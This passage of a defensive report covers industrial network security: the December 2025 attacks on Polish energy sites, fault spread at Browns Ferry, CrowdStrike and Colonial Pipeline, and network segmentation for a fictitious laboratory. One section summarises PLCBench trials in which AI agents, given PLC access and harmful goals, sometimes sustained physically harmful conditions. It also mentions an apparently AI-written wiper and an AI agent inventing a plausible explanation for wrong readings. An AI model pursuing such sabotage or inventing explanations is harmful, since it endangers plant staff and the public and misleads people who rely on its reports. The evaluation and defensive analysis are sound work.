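On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, intruders attacked wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer in Poland. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, investigated. It published its main findings in January 2026 in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, and a second report on the smaller of the two plants in August.

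| Target | What the intruders did | Effect on the physical process |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled controllers and communication devices | Generation continued, but the grid operators lost contact |
| Large plant, with nearly 500,000 heat customers | Tried to destroy data on its computers | None reported |
| Manufacturer | Ran a script that destroys files | None reported |
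| Smaller plant, with heat for 50,000 residents | Stopped PLCs | A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down briefly |

Every affected farm had a device that served as both its firewall and its remote-access gateway, and that accepted logins from the internet with only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the intruders access to many farms, although they erased the logs that could have confirmed this.

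Many of the farms had divided their networks. This didn't help, because the same device enforced the divisions and the intruders had administrator rights on it. They probably used those rights to find an account with access to every part of the network. Otherwise, they could have changed the rules that divided it.

Many controllers behind the firewall still had their factory passwords. The intruders loaded corrupted software onto some, deleted the files on others, and reset communication devices in a way that would slow repairs. Operators' computers survived where the administrator password differed from the usual one, because the intruders could not get in. The farms kept generating power because the intruders had destroyed the remote-control equipment, not the generating equipment. CERT Polska warns that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but even losing all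 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

The first signs of an intruder at the large plant date from between March and May 2025. In July the intruder copied the database of the plant's login service, which holds credentials for the whole organisation. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group returned at the end of the year. On 29 December, the intruder used the login service to send a wiper, a program that destroys data, to computers across the network. Antivirus software did not recognise the wiper, but a separate monitoring program had placed decoy files on the computers and blocked the wiper when it began to change them. By then the wiper had started on more than 100 machines. A second attempt the same day also failed.

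CERT Polska judged that a language model probably wrote the script at the manufacturer. The script contained comments that made little sense, and it overwrote files using a method that was apparently meant to save time but was slower than overwriting them completely. The intruders had entered through another remote-access device, whose settings someone had earlier stolen and posted on a criminal forum.

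The smaller plant is the most instructive case because the route into it did not look like an entrance. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders from a wind farm to the plant over a private cellular network that the regional grid operator ran to communicate with equipment at its customers' sites. A router at the wind farm was connected to both the farm's own network and the cellular one. At the plant, a controller that still had its factory password was connected to both the cellular network and the plant's OT.

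The grid operator required farms to send their data over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to attack the operator. But its private cellular network allowed any connected device to contact any other, so its customers had no protection from each other. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use such networks and found the same setting to be common in Poland. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attack was the first known to reach OT through a private cellular network.

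The intruders began to scan the cellular network on 18 December. Once inside the plant, they tried twice, three days apart, to log in to its firewall. Both attempts failed, but this made no difference because the intruders were already behind the firewall. They scanned the plant's internal network on 21 December and connected to three of its PLCs on 25 December.

The attack itself began at about 5:30 on the morning of 29 December. The intruders switched PLCs to stop mode and set passwords so that staff could not restart them. The turbine and the water treatment system shut down at about seven. The operators started repairs half an hour later, while the intruders were still in the network, and the intruders stayed until about 10:10. The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded saved copies of their programs. This shortened the outage but also erased the controllers'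 logs. No customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska has not published a cost for any of the sites.

Analysts disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlaps with that of Static Tundra, a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

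### Disabling the computers or commanding the process

At Maersk and TSMC, the malware disabled computers that the work depended on. At the smaller Polish plant, the intruders sent commands to the controllers that ran the process. Both kinds of attack can stop production, but they differ in the harm they can do and the repairs they require.

When malware disables the computers around a process, the result depends on how soon the process needs them. The Polish farms kept generating without theirs, but Maersk's terminals could not move containers. If the fictitious site lost its supervisory system, the incubator's PLC would keep holding 37 °C, but the warehouse trucks would stop after finishing their last jobs. Staff would then have to reinstall the computers, which is slow, but they could still trust the incubator.

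An intruder who controls the process can change the temperature itself. The cells might be ruined before anyone notices a fault, and staff would then have to check the controllers' programs and everything the site made in the meantime. Stopping a PLC, as in Poland, is the crudest command of this kind. More elaborate attacks on control and protection functions, of which Stuxnet and Triton are the best known, require knowledge of the particular process.

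*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to command a process than to reach its controller. The study used four commercial PLCs connected to simulated processes. In 240 trials, AI agents received network access to a PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal. They did not know how the controller's program worked or which of its values mattered.

| Furthest point reached | Trials |
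|---|---|
| No valid reading from the PLC | 98 |
| A change to a value that the process used, but no lasting harm | 62 |
| The full harmful condition, sustained | 75 |
| Other partial progress | 5 |

In 137 trials, the agent changed something that mattered to the process, but in almost half of these it did not achieve its goal. For example, a controller's program can overwrite a changed value moments later, or the change may be too small to last. After making such a change, agents that could see more of the process succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. A site therefore has reason to protect its process readings too.

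The overall success rate of 31% is not the probability that an attack on a real site would succeed, because the agents faced no operators and started with a connection to the PLC, which the intruders in Poland needed days to obtain. But the trials show that an attacker who has access and lacks expert knowledge of the process can sometimes cause physical harm with an AI agent's help.

### How often does each happen?

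The available counts are too patchy to give a rate for either kind of attack. CERT Polska says only that publicly reported attacks rarely affect both IT and physical industrial equipment. Its own investigation, based on logs, recovered devices and information from the affected organisations, found that at least 33 sites were attacked on one day and reports an interrupted physical process at one of them. That is about 3%, but it describes a single campaign, and the percentage would have been much higher if the intruders had also chosen to interrupt generation at the farms, as they could have done.

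Poland's domestic intelligence service has named five towns where attackers breached water treatment facilities in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media. The list includes only known breaches and leaves out failed attempts, so a waterworks cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

Published cases probably also overstate the share of attacks that disable computers, because a ransom note on thousands of screens is harder to miss than a stopped turbine, which looks like an ordinary breakdown. Contractors were doing maintenance at the smaller Polish plant on the day of the attack, and the plant at first assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Without those other attacks, the stoppage might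 well have been recorded as a contractor's error.

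## How do faults spread when nobody is attacking?

Staff at the Polish plant first guessed that a contractor had made a mistake. This was reasonable, because an ordinary fault can stop a turbine just as an intruder can. Faults also spread through the same connections that intruders use, but without anyone having to steal a password. The equipment that passes a fault on is usually working as its owners intended.

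### Excess traffic: Browns Ferry, 2006

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. These pumps push water through the reactor core. Without them, the reactor has too little flow for its power and can become unstable. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required. It had been running at 40% power, and all its safety systems worked as designed, according to a letter to Congress from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2007).

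The electronic controllers that set the pumps' speed had stopped responding. A water-treatment controller, built from two PLCs so that one could back up the other, had failed at the same moment. All these devices shared one network. According to NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007), the owner concluded that excessive traffic on that network had made the pump controllers malfunction.

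On a basic network of this kind, some messages go to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them even when they are meant for another. The network at Browns Ferry ran at 10 megabits per second, enough for nearly 15,000 of the smallest possible messages every second. Staff tested the pump controllers and found that the network could carry enough traffic to make them fail. The plant had two pumps and two PLCs, but sharing a network led to a common-cause failure.

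Nobody established where the traffic came from. The PLCs may have malfunctioned and flooded the network, or another source may have overwhelmed both them and the pump controllers. The PLC manufacturer thought the second explanation more likely. The NRC ruled out a cyber attack, partly because the control network had no physical or electrical connection to networks that reached outside the plant, but that isolation could not stop a flood of traffic that started inside.

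The owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, and did the same at Unit 2. It then developed a firewall to limit the traffic that reaches each vulnerable controller. The NRC lists incompatible devices and unplanned expansion among the major contributors to such failures, and a laboratory that keeps adding instruments risks both. An AI agent could also flood the network if it kept repeating a failed request as fast as its software allowed.

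### A trusted update: CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that looks for signs of intruders on its customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. No worm had to break into these devices, and the number affected averages almost 110,000 for each of the 78 minutes before the update was withdrawn.

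CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the error. The update contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. Each rule could compare 21 values, but the software on the customer's computer supplied only 20. This mismatch had existed since February but did no harm as long as the rules accepted anything in the 21st position. On 19 July, one new rule required a particular value there. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list into other memory and crashed Windows.

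CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but every test rule accepted anything in the 21st position. CrowdStrike had also written its pre-release checking program on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so the program approved the faulty update. Four earlier updates had worked, but none had used the 21st value, so their success was weak evidence of safety. A site that gives an AI agent more authority after a few months without incident could make the same mistake if the agent has not yet faced difficult cases.

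Cautious customers could run a version of the software one or two releases old, but this gave them little protection because it did not delay the rule files, which CrowdStrike treated as data and sent out separately. The company has since begun to release these files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

The crashes also reached factories. *Tesla halted some production lines due to global IT outage* (Jin and Sriram, 2024) quotes an internal Tesla email that lists "manufacturing devices" among the affected machines. Business Insider, citing unnamed sources, reported that the halted lines were in Texas and Nevada. Mercedes-Benz said the outage had partly affected its global production network (DW, 2024).

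Control Global's *CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Stuxnet demonstrated the cyber fragility of IT and OT* describes effects on operators' screens, stores of past readings and engineering workstations that ran Windows and CrowdStrike's software. But it describes the effects on operational technology (OT) as less noticeable than those on IT. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) can run without those Windows computers.

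CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Customers initially had to repair them by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs only on 22 July. About 97% of its Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

### Dependence on an outside service: Colonial Pipeline, 2021

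The Colonial Pipeline shutdown began with an attack, but it is relevant here because the attack is not known to have affected the equipment that moved the fuel. On 7 May 2021, Colonial, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered that criminals had encrypted its business computers and were demanding a ransom.

The company then stopped the pipeline itself. A month later, its chief executive, Joseph Blount, explained why in sworn testimony, published in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). The investigation had found the attack only in the IT network, but he thought even a "one percent chance" of an intruder in OT justified the shutdown. Colonial had no quick way to confirm that its OT was clean, so it had to treat the OT as compromised.

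Restarting the pipeline was harder than stopping it. Blount said Colonial first had to restore critical IT systems so that it could run the pipeline safely and securely. The stoppage lasted from Friday until the following Wednesday afternoon, which delayed roughly half a billion gallons of fuel at the usual 100 million gallons a day. One senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations ran dry, and panic buying made the shortage worse.

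Staff ran small portions of the pipeline by hand to ease the shortage. They considered running the whole system that way but concluded that repairing the computers would be quicker. Blount added that many people who had operated such pipelines manually had retired or were retiring. The US pipeline regulator later alleged that Colonial's failure to prepare for a manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the national impact, and proposed a penalty of $986,400, according to Luczak's *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*.

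Colonial could disconnect its OT from its business network but could not keep operating afterwards, so it lacked the kind of isolation that matters here. The service it depended on was outside the control network but inside the company. A laboratory whose agent uses a model hosted by an outside provider has less control, because its staff cannot repair the provider's computers. At the fictitious site, an outage of a few days could spoil the cultures that rely on robots to change their liquid.

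### Wrong data accepted as true

Staff can notice a frozen controller or a blank screen, but a thermometer that reads low causes no alarm. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the damage can grow in a self-driving laboratory, because a silently failed run produces corrupted data that later experiments build on.

Suppose the agent at the fictitious site is looking for the nutrient concentration that makes cells grow fastest, which is 2 grams per litre. The agent starts by testing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 grams per litre. An air bubble in the 5-gram sample scatters the light that the analyser uses to estimate the number of cells.

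1. **The record.** The analyser reports very dense growth at 5 grams. The database stores the number without any trace of the bubble, so it looks as reliable as the other four.
2. **The next experiment.** The agent takes 5 grams as the best result and tests 4.6, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.4. Growth is poor in all four. The agent could suspect the earlier reading, but it concludes that the best amount lies in a very narrow range around 5.
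3. **The one after that.** It tests 4.9, 4.95, 5.05 and 5.1, with the same result.

Twelve of the 13 results now in the database are accurate, but the agent has wasted eight experiments searching in the wrong place. If the production line adopts 5 grams, the error spreads beyond the laboratory. If the company trains a prediction program on the database, the error also enters projects that never used that analyser. A single repeat of the 5-gram test would probably have exposed it. Good planning software can prevent this kind of compounding by allowing for uncertain measurements and repeating surprising ones, provided someone has built in the repeats.

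AI adds its own errors to those of the instruments. A model can misread a correct measurement or invent a plausible reason for a wrong one, as the Google agent did when it attributed its dye readings to poor mixing. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that the fluency of newer models makes unsupported statements harder to detect. A convincing but wrong explanation can be harder to notice than a strange reading from a faulty sensor.

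The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that mixes and heats powders to make compounds predicted by computer. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%), which they presented as new materials. Setty and colleagues also cite this success rate. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, objected that the software's reading of X-ray patterns was unreliable. They argued that many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software had assumed.

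Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a correction to a "flagship" result in autonomous materials discovery. They do not name the laboratory in their summary, but the description fits the A-Lab. The correction redefined "novel" as new to the prediction platform, whereas readers had taken it to mean new to science. It also removed one compound that had leaked from the training data.

The dispute is about what powders the robots produced and whether anyone had made them before. Both questions depend on how the data are interpreted, and the robots' success rate does not measure whether that interpretation is correct. Another laboratory's planning program that treated all 41 as confirmed new materials would have inherited the errors without any fault in its own equipment.

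### How well do models recognise laboratory hazards?

An agent can also misjudge whether an experiment is safe. If it overlooks a hazard and records "safe to proceed", later steps rely on another false entry. Two benchmarks measure this, but the models they tested are now fairly old.

LabSafety Bench, first published in 2024, tests models on hazards and their consequences, using text and images. It has multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended items. The paper reports that none of the 19 models evaluated scored above 70% at identifying hazards.

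*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenes of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, recorded by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Its 164 tasks were based on US workplace-safety rules. Models first answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a more open test, they had to name what was unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan of action. For the more dangerous tasks, the correct plan was to stop and alert a person, or to refuse.

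The table gives some of the results in per cent, with each model's year of release.

| | Multiple choice | Open test, safety score | Open test, plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 73.2 | 41.7 | 32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 73.2 | 51.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 77.1 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 76.4 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

Across all models, scores fell by an average of 32.0% on the open test. People's scores fell by less than five points, so the open test was not much harder for them. A company that checks an agent with a multiple-choice safety quiz would therefore learn little about the plans it will write. In the two most dangerous categories, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk in about a third of the tasks, compared with 5.5% for people. GPT-4o, an older model, did slightly better at 28.6%, so newer models do not improve on every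 kind of mistake.

These percentages measure the models' written answers, not accident rates, because no robot carried out their plans. GPT-5.2 helped generate the tasks, although the researchers selected the final set and people wrote the reference answers for the open test. Developers have since released several stronger generations of models, so the scores probably understate what newer models can do. The scores are still a reason for a laboratory to test the exact model it intends to use, on pictures of its own benches.

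### Many sites, one model

If many sites use the same AI model, one fault could affect them all at once. This is an inference from how such systems are built, and the nearest documented parallel is the CrowdStrike outage. It could happen in at least three ways.

If the provider released a new version of the model that interpreted "warm the plate" as 42 °C instead of 37 °C, every site using the latest version would begin to overheat its cultures on the same day. A small change to the standing instructions that accompany each request could have the same effect, and a provider might test such a change less thoroughly than a new model, just as CrowdStrike tested its rule files less thoroughly than its software.

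The provider could also have an outage. Every site would then lose its agent at the same time, and the sites might all need the same spare technicians or cloud laboratory. A plan to borrow capacity from a neighbour fails if the neighbour uses the same provider.

The third possibility is harder to notice, because nothing changes or stops. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes when given similar evidence. If two laboratories use the same model to interpret an ambiguous X-ray pattern, they may well reach the same wrong answer, and each could take the other's result as independent confirmation. Using a second company's model may help less than expected. The leading models in LABSHIELD have similar overall scores, which is consistent with shared weaknesses but does not show that they fail on the same tasks.

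Sharing an agent platform creates a related risk, even when the models differ. An error in Osprey, a framework used by several accelerators, could disable its command checks at all of them. Facilities can guard against this by installing new versions at different times or by also having limits in the equipment.

Sharing a model also has advantages, because more users find more faults and one correction can reach everyone quickly. A site can keep much of this benefit by staying on one version of the model and testing each new version on a single robot before updating the others. This protects the site from a bad update, but not from an outage or a mistake that was already in the model.

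### Which of these routes can segmentation block?

Segmentation works best against excess traffic. A boundary that passes only specified messages, at a limited rate, can keep a flood of traffic in one zone from reaching another. Devices in the same zone as the source remain exposed. For this reason, the owner of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant put firewalls directly in front of individual controllers.

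Segmentation helps against a bad update only if the boundary holds updates back. Computers that did not connect during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing its faulty update were unaffected, whatever the reason. But many sites deliberately let security updates from trusted suppliers through their firewalls, and the suppliers' mistakes come through with them. Holding every update for a day and trying it on one machine first would have prevented most of the harm. However, those updates are meant to help computers recognise new attacks, so holding them delays that protection by a day. The delay is probably worth accepting for a controller that rarely changes and has no direct connection to the office, but it may not be for an office computer that receives email.

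Segmentation can keep malware in the business network away from OT and give operators better grounds for believing that OT is clean, which Colonial lacked. It cannot replace a service that has stopped. Staff can also cause an outage by closing the boundary in an emergency if the equipment behind it needs data from the other side. Before relying on a boundary, a site has to know how long each zone can work with it closed.

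Firewalls don't stop wrong data, because a false temperature reading has the same format, source and destination as a true one. Even a data diode that only lets data out of the laboratory would send the office a cell count made wrong by a bubble, and an agent there could use it to plan the next day's work.

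## How is an industrial network divided, and how far does that limit spread?

A firewall can restrict which machines may send readings to which others, although it cannot distinguish a true temperature reading from a false one. Designers of industrial networks use these restrictions to confine an intruder or a worm to the part of the site where it started. How well this works depends on where they draw the boundaries and which connections they leave across them.

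### Zones, conduits and security levels

Designers usually divide an industrial network by following IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. They group the equipment into zones, list the conduits between them, set a security level for each, and permit only the traffic that each conduit needs. NCSC recommends the zone model and the part of the standard that covers risk assessment.

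Zones don't have to match departments. A designer would probably split the 20 machines in the fictitious site's laboratory into several zones. The incubators hold valuable cells, and their controllers rarely change. Some analysers depend on old computers that the manufacturer no longer updates. A newly delivered robot may carry malware, as TSMC's tool did, so it needs its own zone until staff have scanned it. *CI Fortify*, the Australian Signals Directorate's July 2026 guidance on isolating vital systems, likewise groups machines that are similarly critical and similarly exposed to attack.

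The guidance tells owners to record, for each connection, who owns the systems it joins, whether a third party provides it, what information passes through it and how long the site can do without it. NCSC also wants a senior person to be accountable for the risk of each new connection. Part of the list for the incubator zone could look like this:

| Conduit | What needs to pass | What the rule permits |
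|---|---|---|
| Incubators to the office | Temperature readings | Readings only, by way of a copy outside the zone |
| Supervisory system to incubators | Set points | One sender and one type of command |
| Incubator supplier to incubators | Repairs, a few times a year | A supervised connection that stays closed the rest of the time |
| Office to incubators | Nothing | No conduit |

The scheduling agent needs conduits to the three groups it serves, which makes it a possible bridge between them.

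A list like this protects the site only if it is complete. NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may be part of the network's edge even if the network diagram omits it. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, the firewall did not cover the cellular route that the intruders used.

IEC 62443 numbers its security levels from 1 to 4 according to the threat a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse, level 2 deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 skilled attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 similar attackers with far greater resources. The designer sets a target level for each zone and compares it with what the equipment can achieve. If an old controller falls short, a stricter firewall in front of it can partly compensate.

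The scale leads owners to ask who would want to attack them. That is a reasonable way to judge the risk from intruders, but it can miss worms, which also spread to organizations nobody targeted. Maersk caught NotPetya because it filed tax returns in Ukraine, and a similar worm can reach a small laboratory just as easily.

### What a firewall can check

A firewall checks each message against a list of rules. For firewalls that run on individual machines, NCSC recommends refusing all traffic by default and adding exceptions for authorised traffic. A firewall that instead permits everything except known dangers will let new ones through.

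The simplest rules filter messages only by address, protocol and port (a number that indicates which service a message is for). NCSC considers this the minimum filtering between OT zones. A stateful firewall also tracks connections, so it can admit a reply to a request from inside but block the same message if it was unsolicited.

Neither check separates reading a temperature from changing one. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, both operations use the same port, and a number in each message specifies the operation. For example, 3 means read stored values and 6 means write one. A firewall that uses deep packet inspection examines the content of each message, so it can pass messages with a 3 and drop those with a 6. An office program could then read the incubator's temperature but not change the set point.

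Inspecting encrypted traffic creates a security risk because the firewall has to decrypt messages to read them. NCSC points out that an intruder who takes over the firewall may then be able to read or alter the decrypted traffic.

Intruders took over the firewalls at the Polish wind and solar farms. To prevent this, the Australian guidance requires owners to secure the connections staff use to administer such devices, ideally with separate cables and dedicated computers. An intruder on the office network could still send messages to a firewall set up this way, but could not open its settings page. NCSC wants boundary devices to be modern, supported and easy to replace, since an owner can usually update them without stopping the industrial process they protect.

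### The buffer network

A buffer network between IT and OT (a demilitarised zone) is most useful for connections that companies are reluctant to give up, such as the office's access to temperature records.

The laboratory keeps its own record server and sends a copy of the readings to a second server in the buffer network, rather than attaching one server to both the laboratory and office networks. Office staff query the second server. An intruder who takes it over can falsify what the office sees, but still has to cross another firewall to reach an incubator. NCSC adds that older industrial protocols should stay inside isolated parts of the OT network and exchanges with the office should use secure, standard protocols.

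Suppliers also need access to the industrial network. In a brokered connection, the technician who services the filling line connects to a computer in the buffer network, called the broker, which opens a separate connection to the one machine that needs repair. The technician's laptop never connects to the production line. The broker can require a second proof of identity as well as a password, record the session and close the connection at an agreed time. NCSC recommends one well-maintained broker for all suppliers instead of a separate entrance for each. This leaves fewer entrances to maintain but makes the broker an attractive target, as the remote-access gateways at the Polish farms were.

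NCSC also wants every connection to start from inside OT. The firewall can then refuse all attempts from outside, and an intruder who scans the boundary finds no open service to attack. Outbound connections still let data in through replies, which only a data diode blocks. A computer that fetches updates, for example, can receive a faulty one like CrowdStrike's.

### Why virtual LANs are a weak boundary

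Giving every zone its own cables, and its own switches to join them, is expensive. A virtual local area network (VLAN) divides a network through settings instead. A switch marks each message with a number, such as 10 for the office and 20 for the laboratory, and delivers it only to connections with the same number. Most companies already own switches that can do this.

The Australian Signals Directorate considers administrative controls, which include VLANs, only "minimally effective" at separating vital from non-vital systems. The main weakness is that the boundary is only a setting, so anyone who can administer the switch can remove it, and a technician can remove it accidentally by typing the wrong number.

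The precautions in the guidance suggest other ways a VLAN can fail. Some switches copy their VLAN settings to one another, which spreads a single bad change across the site, so the guidance recommends configuring each switch by hand. Some switches also negotiate with the connected device over whether to open a trunk, a link that carries many VLANs at once. A computer that imitates a switch can use this to open a trunk, so owners should turn negotiation off.

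The groups also share hardware. A VLAN would keep one group's broadcast messages away from another group's devices, but a flood of traffic like the one at Browns Ferry could still fill a cable that both use. If a switch they share breaks, both groups lose their connection.

VLANs can still be useful. The Australian guidance compares them with complete physical separation and is meant for operators of critical services who expect attacks by foreign states. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) lists VLANs among the techniques that give older sites a useful starting point, though it warns that staff can misconfigure them. A worm such as NotPetya does not reconfigure switches, so VLANs with a firewall between them might well have contained it if the firewall had blocked the Windows traffic it used to spread.

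The Australian guidance allows VLANs as an interim measure and for dividing systems within one security domain. At the fictitious site, a VLAN would therefore be suitable for separating analysers from incubators, but not the office from the laboratory.

The guidance also tells operators to treat any service from a telecommunications carrier as potentially hostile and to encrypt what they send over it with a dedicated device, not with the encryption built into OT equipment.

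### Checking each request by identity

Microsegmentation divides a zone further, sometimes down to single devices, to limit how far an intruder can move within it. NCSC gives the example of a sensor that can communicate with its own controller but not with other devices in the zone. CISA describes permissions for individual values inside a PLC, which could let a program read an incubator's temperature but not change its set point.

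Zero trust goes further by checking the sender's identity, the context and the risk for every request, even those from inside the network. On a conventional network, anyone using the supervisory computer can change the incubator's set point. Under zero trust, a technician would first have to prove their identity in two ways, from a computer the site recognises, and would then receive permission for that one task for a limited time.

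CISA bases its case for this on how recent intruders have behaved. Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, has copied login databases from office networks. If OT uses the same login service, the stolen credentials can work there too. Other intruders have come in through suppliers' remote access or infected updates. In each case, the intrusion looks like authorized access at the network boundary.

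The same guidance says that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so the usual workaround is to put the access check on the last device before the controller that can perform it, either a broker or a gateway that wraps the old protocol in an encrypted tunnel. An intruder who gets behind that device can still command the controller without a password.

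Other limits come from the need to keep the process running:

- **Delay.** Encryption takes time, which a fast control loop may not have. CISA generally considers digital signatures more important for OT. They reveal tampering but leave the message readable, and equipment can keep communicating if a certificate expires.
- **Emergencies.** CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable, and NCSC wants any use of an emergency account to trigger the highest level of alarm.
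- **Fragile equipment.** Even making a list of devices carries a risk, because an ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline. CISA prefers tools that only listen.
- **Outside services.** Much of the software that watches computers for signs of intrusion needs a connection to its supplier's servers, which an isolated network does not have.

Identity checks also fail when an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen credentials and uses the site's own programming software, because the intruder looks like the engineer. CISA therefore adds monitoring, which is easier in OT because the traffic is so repetitive. An incubator's controller exchanges the same few messages all year, so an unusual command stands out. Monitoring is probably harder in a laboratory where staff rearrange the equipment every month, since much of the unusual traffic there is legitimate.

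For the fictitious site, this suggests putting identity checks where they give the most protection for the least burden. The site could require a check for anyone who connects from outside or changes a controller's program, but not for ordinary sensor readings.

### What the United States requires of pipelines

The law requires operators of the largest American pipelines to segment their networks. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, issued two directives in 2021 in response to the attack on Colonial Pipeline, according to a notice in the Federal Register. One required companies to report incidents, and the other required specific security measures.

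TSA (2022) rewrote the second directive to prescribe outcomes, so companies now have more freedom in how they comply. The first required outcome is that OT can continue to operate safely if IT is compromised, which Colonial could not do.

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) spells out what a company has to produce:

- a list of the ways in which its IT and OT depend on each other
- a list of all external connections to OT
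- a description of its zones, which it has to base on criticality, consequence and operational necessity
- measures that prevent unauthorised communication between zones
- encryption for any OT traffic that passes through the IT network

The directive does not specify a number of zones or a particular firewall. Its list of dependencies is probably the most valuable item for other kinds of site, because it requires no special equipment and exposes the problem that kept Colonial shut. At the fictitious site, the list might show that the filling line depends on an office database to print its labels.

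Dragos, a company that sells industrial security, reports in its summary *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) that a later version of the directive took effect on 3 May 2025 and kept the segmentation requirement. TSA (2026) reports that the rules focus on about 100 of the country's more than 2,200 pipeline operators. These operators carry 85% of its hazardous liquids and natural gas, and all those subject to the directive have approved plans.

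The flexibility has drawbacks. The three companies TSA asked generally found that their first plans needed several revisions because the requirements were unclear. The estimates for keeping the plans, assessments and records up to date add up to about 800 hours a year per company, or 20 weeks of one person's work. A small laboratory could not spare that much staff time, and the figure does not include buying or running equipment.

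### The effect of one shared service

We can use the fictitious site to estimate how far boundaries limit spread. We invented all the probabilities, so the results show how the arrangement behaves, not how likely an attack is.

Suppose an intruder controls the 20 machines in the office. On an undivided network, the intruder can reach all 120 machines on the site. Now put a firewall around each of the six groups, and suppose the intruder gets into each of the other five with a probability of 0.1, independently of the rest. The expected number of machines reached is

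$$20 + 5 \times 20 \times 0.1 = 30.$$

The probability of reaching all six groups is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000.

Next, suppose all six groups use one login service. Each firewall has to let login traffic through, or nobody could start work. An intruder who takes over the service can then reach every group, even though every firewall is working as designed. If the intruder takes over the service with a probability of 0.2, and otherwise faces the same five boundaries as before, the expected number becomes

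$$0.2 \times 120 + 0.8 \times 30 = 48.$$

The probability of losing all six groups is now about 1 in 5. The full range of outcomes looks like this:

| Groups reached, including the office | Machines | Separate logins | Shared login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 59% | 47% |
| 2 | 40 | 33% | 26% |
| 3 | 60 | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| 4 or 5 | 80 or 100 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 120 | 0.001% | 20% |

The shared service raises the average by 60% but makes the loss of the whole site about 20,000 times as likely. An owner who looked only at the average would miss most of the danger. A company that loses one of its six groups can borrow computers and staff from the others, but if it loses all six, it may have to rebuild from nothing, as Maersk nearly did.

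The calculation also helps in choosing what to fix. With these numbers, better firewalls would be the least useful of three options. If they halved the probability of crossing each of the other boundaries, to 0.05, and the site kept the shared login, the expected number would fall from 48 to 44. Halving the probability that the intruder takes over the login service, to 0.1, would lower it to 39. Giving each group its own login would return it to 30.

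CISA advises against any direct link between the login systems of IT and OT. The Australian guidance lists other services the two sides often share, including storage, backups, the servers that run virtual machines, and clock synchronisation. Each could act as the login service does in the example, although control of the clocks gives an intruder much less power than control of the passwords.

Separate logins help only if their passwords differ. An administrator who chooses the same password for both systems links them again, and that link does not appear on any network diagram.

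The assumption of independence is also optimistic. In the calculation, the intruder always attacks from the office, but a real one could move from each captured group to the next, as the intruders in Poland moved from a wind farm to a power plant. If every captured group gives the intruder a further chance of 0.1 to enter each remaining group, the expected number of captured machines rises from 30 to about 35, even with separate logins. The probability of losing all six groups rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 160. Identical firewalls would raise that probability further, because they would share the same flaws.

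The harm from an intrusion depends on which machines the intruder reaches and what they can do with them, as well as how many they reach. Losing 20 office computers might lose the company a week of invoices, while losing one incubator controller could destroy a year's work. The intruder may also reach a machine and be unable to do much with it, as often happened to the AI agents in the PLCBench trials. A better calculation would weight each group of machines by the harm that losing it would cause. The strongest boundary would then probably go around a few machines in the laboratory.

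### Evidence from real sites

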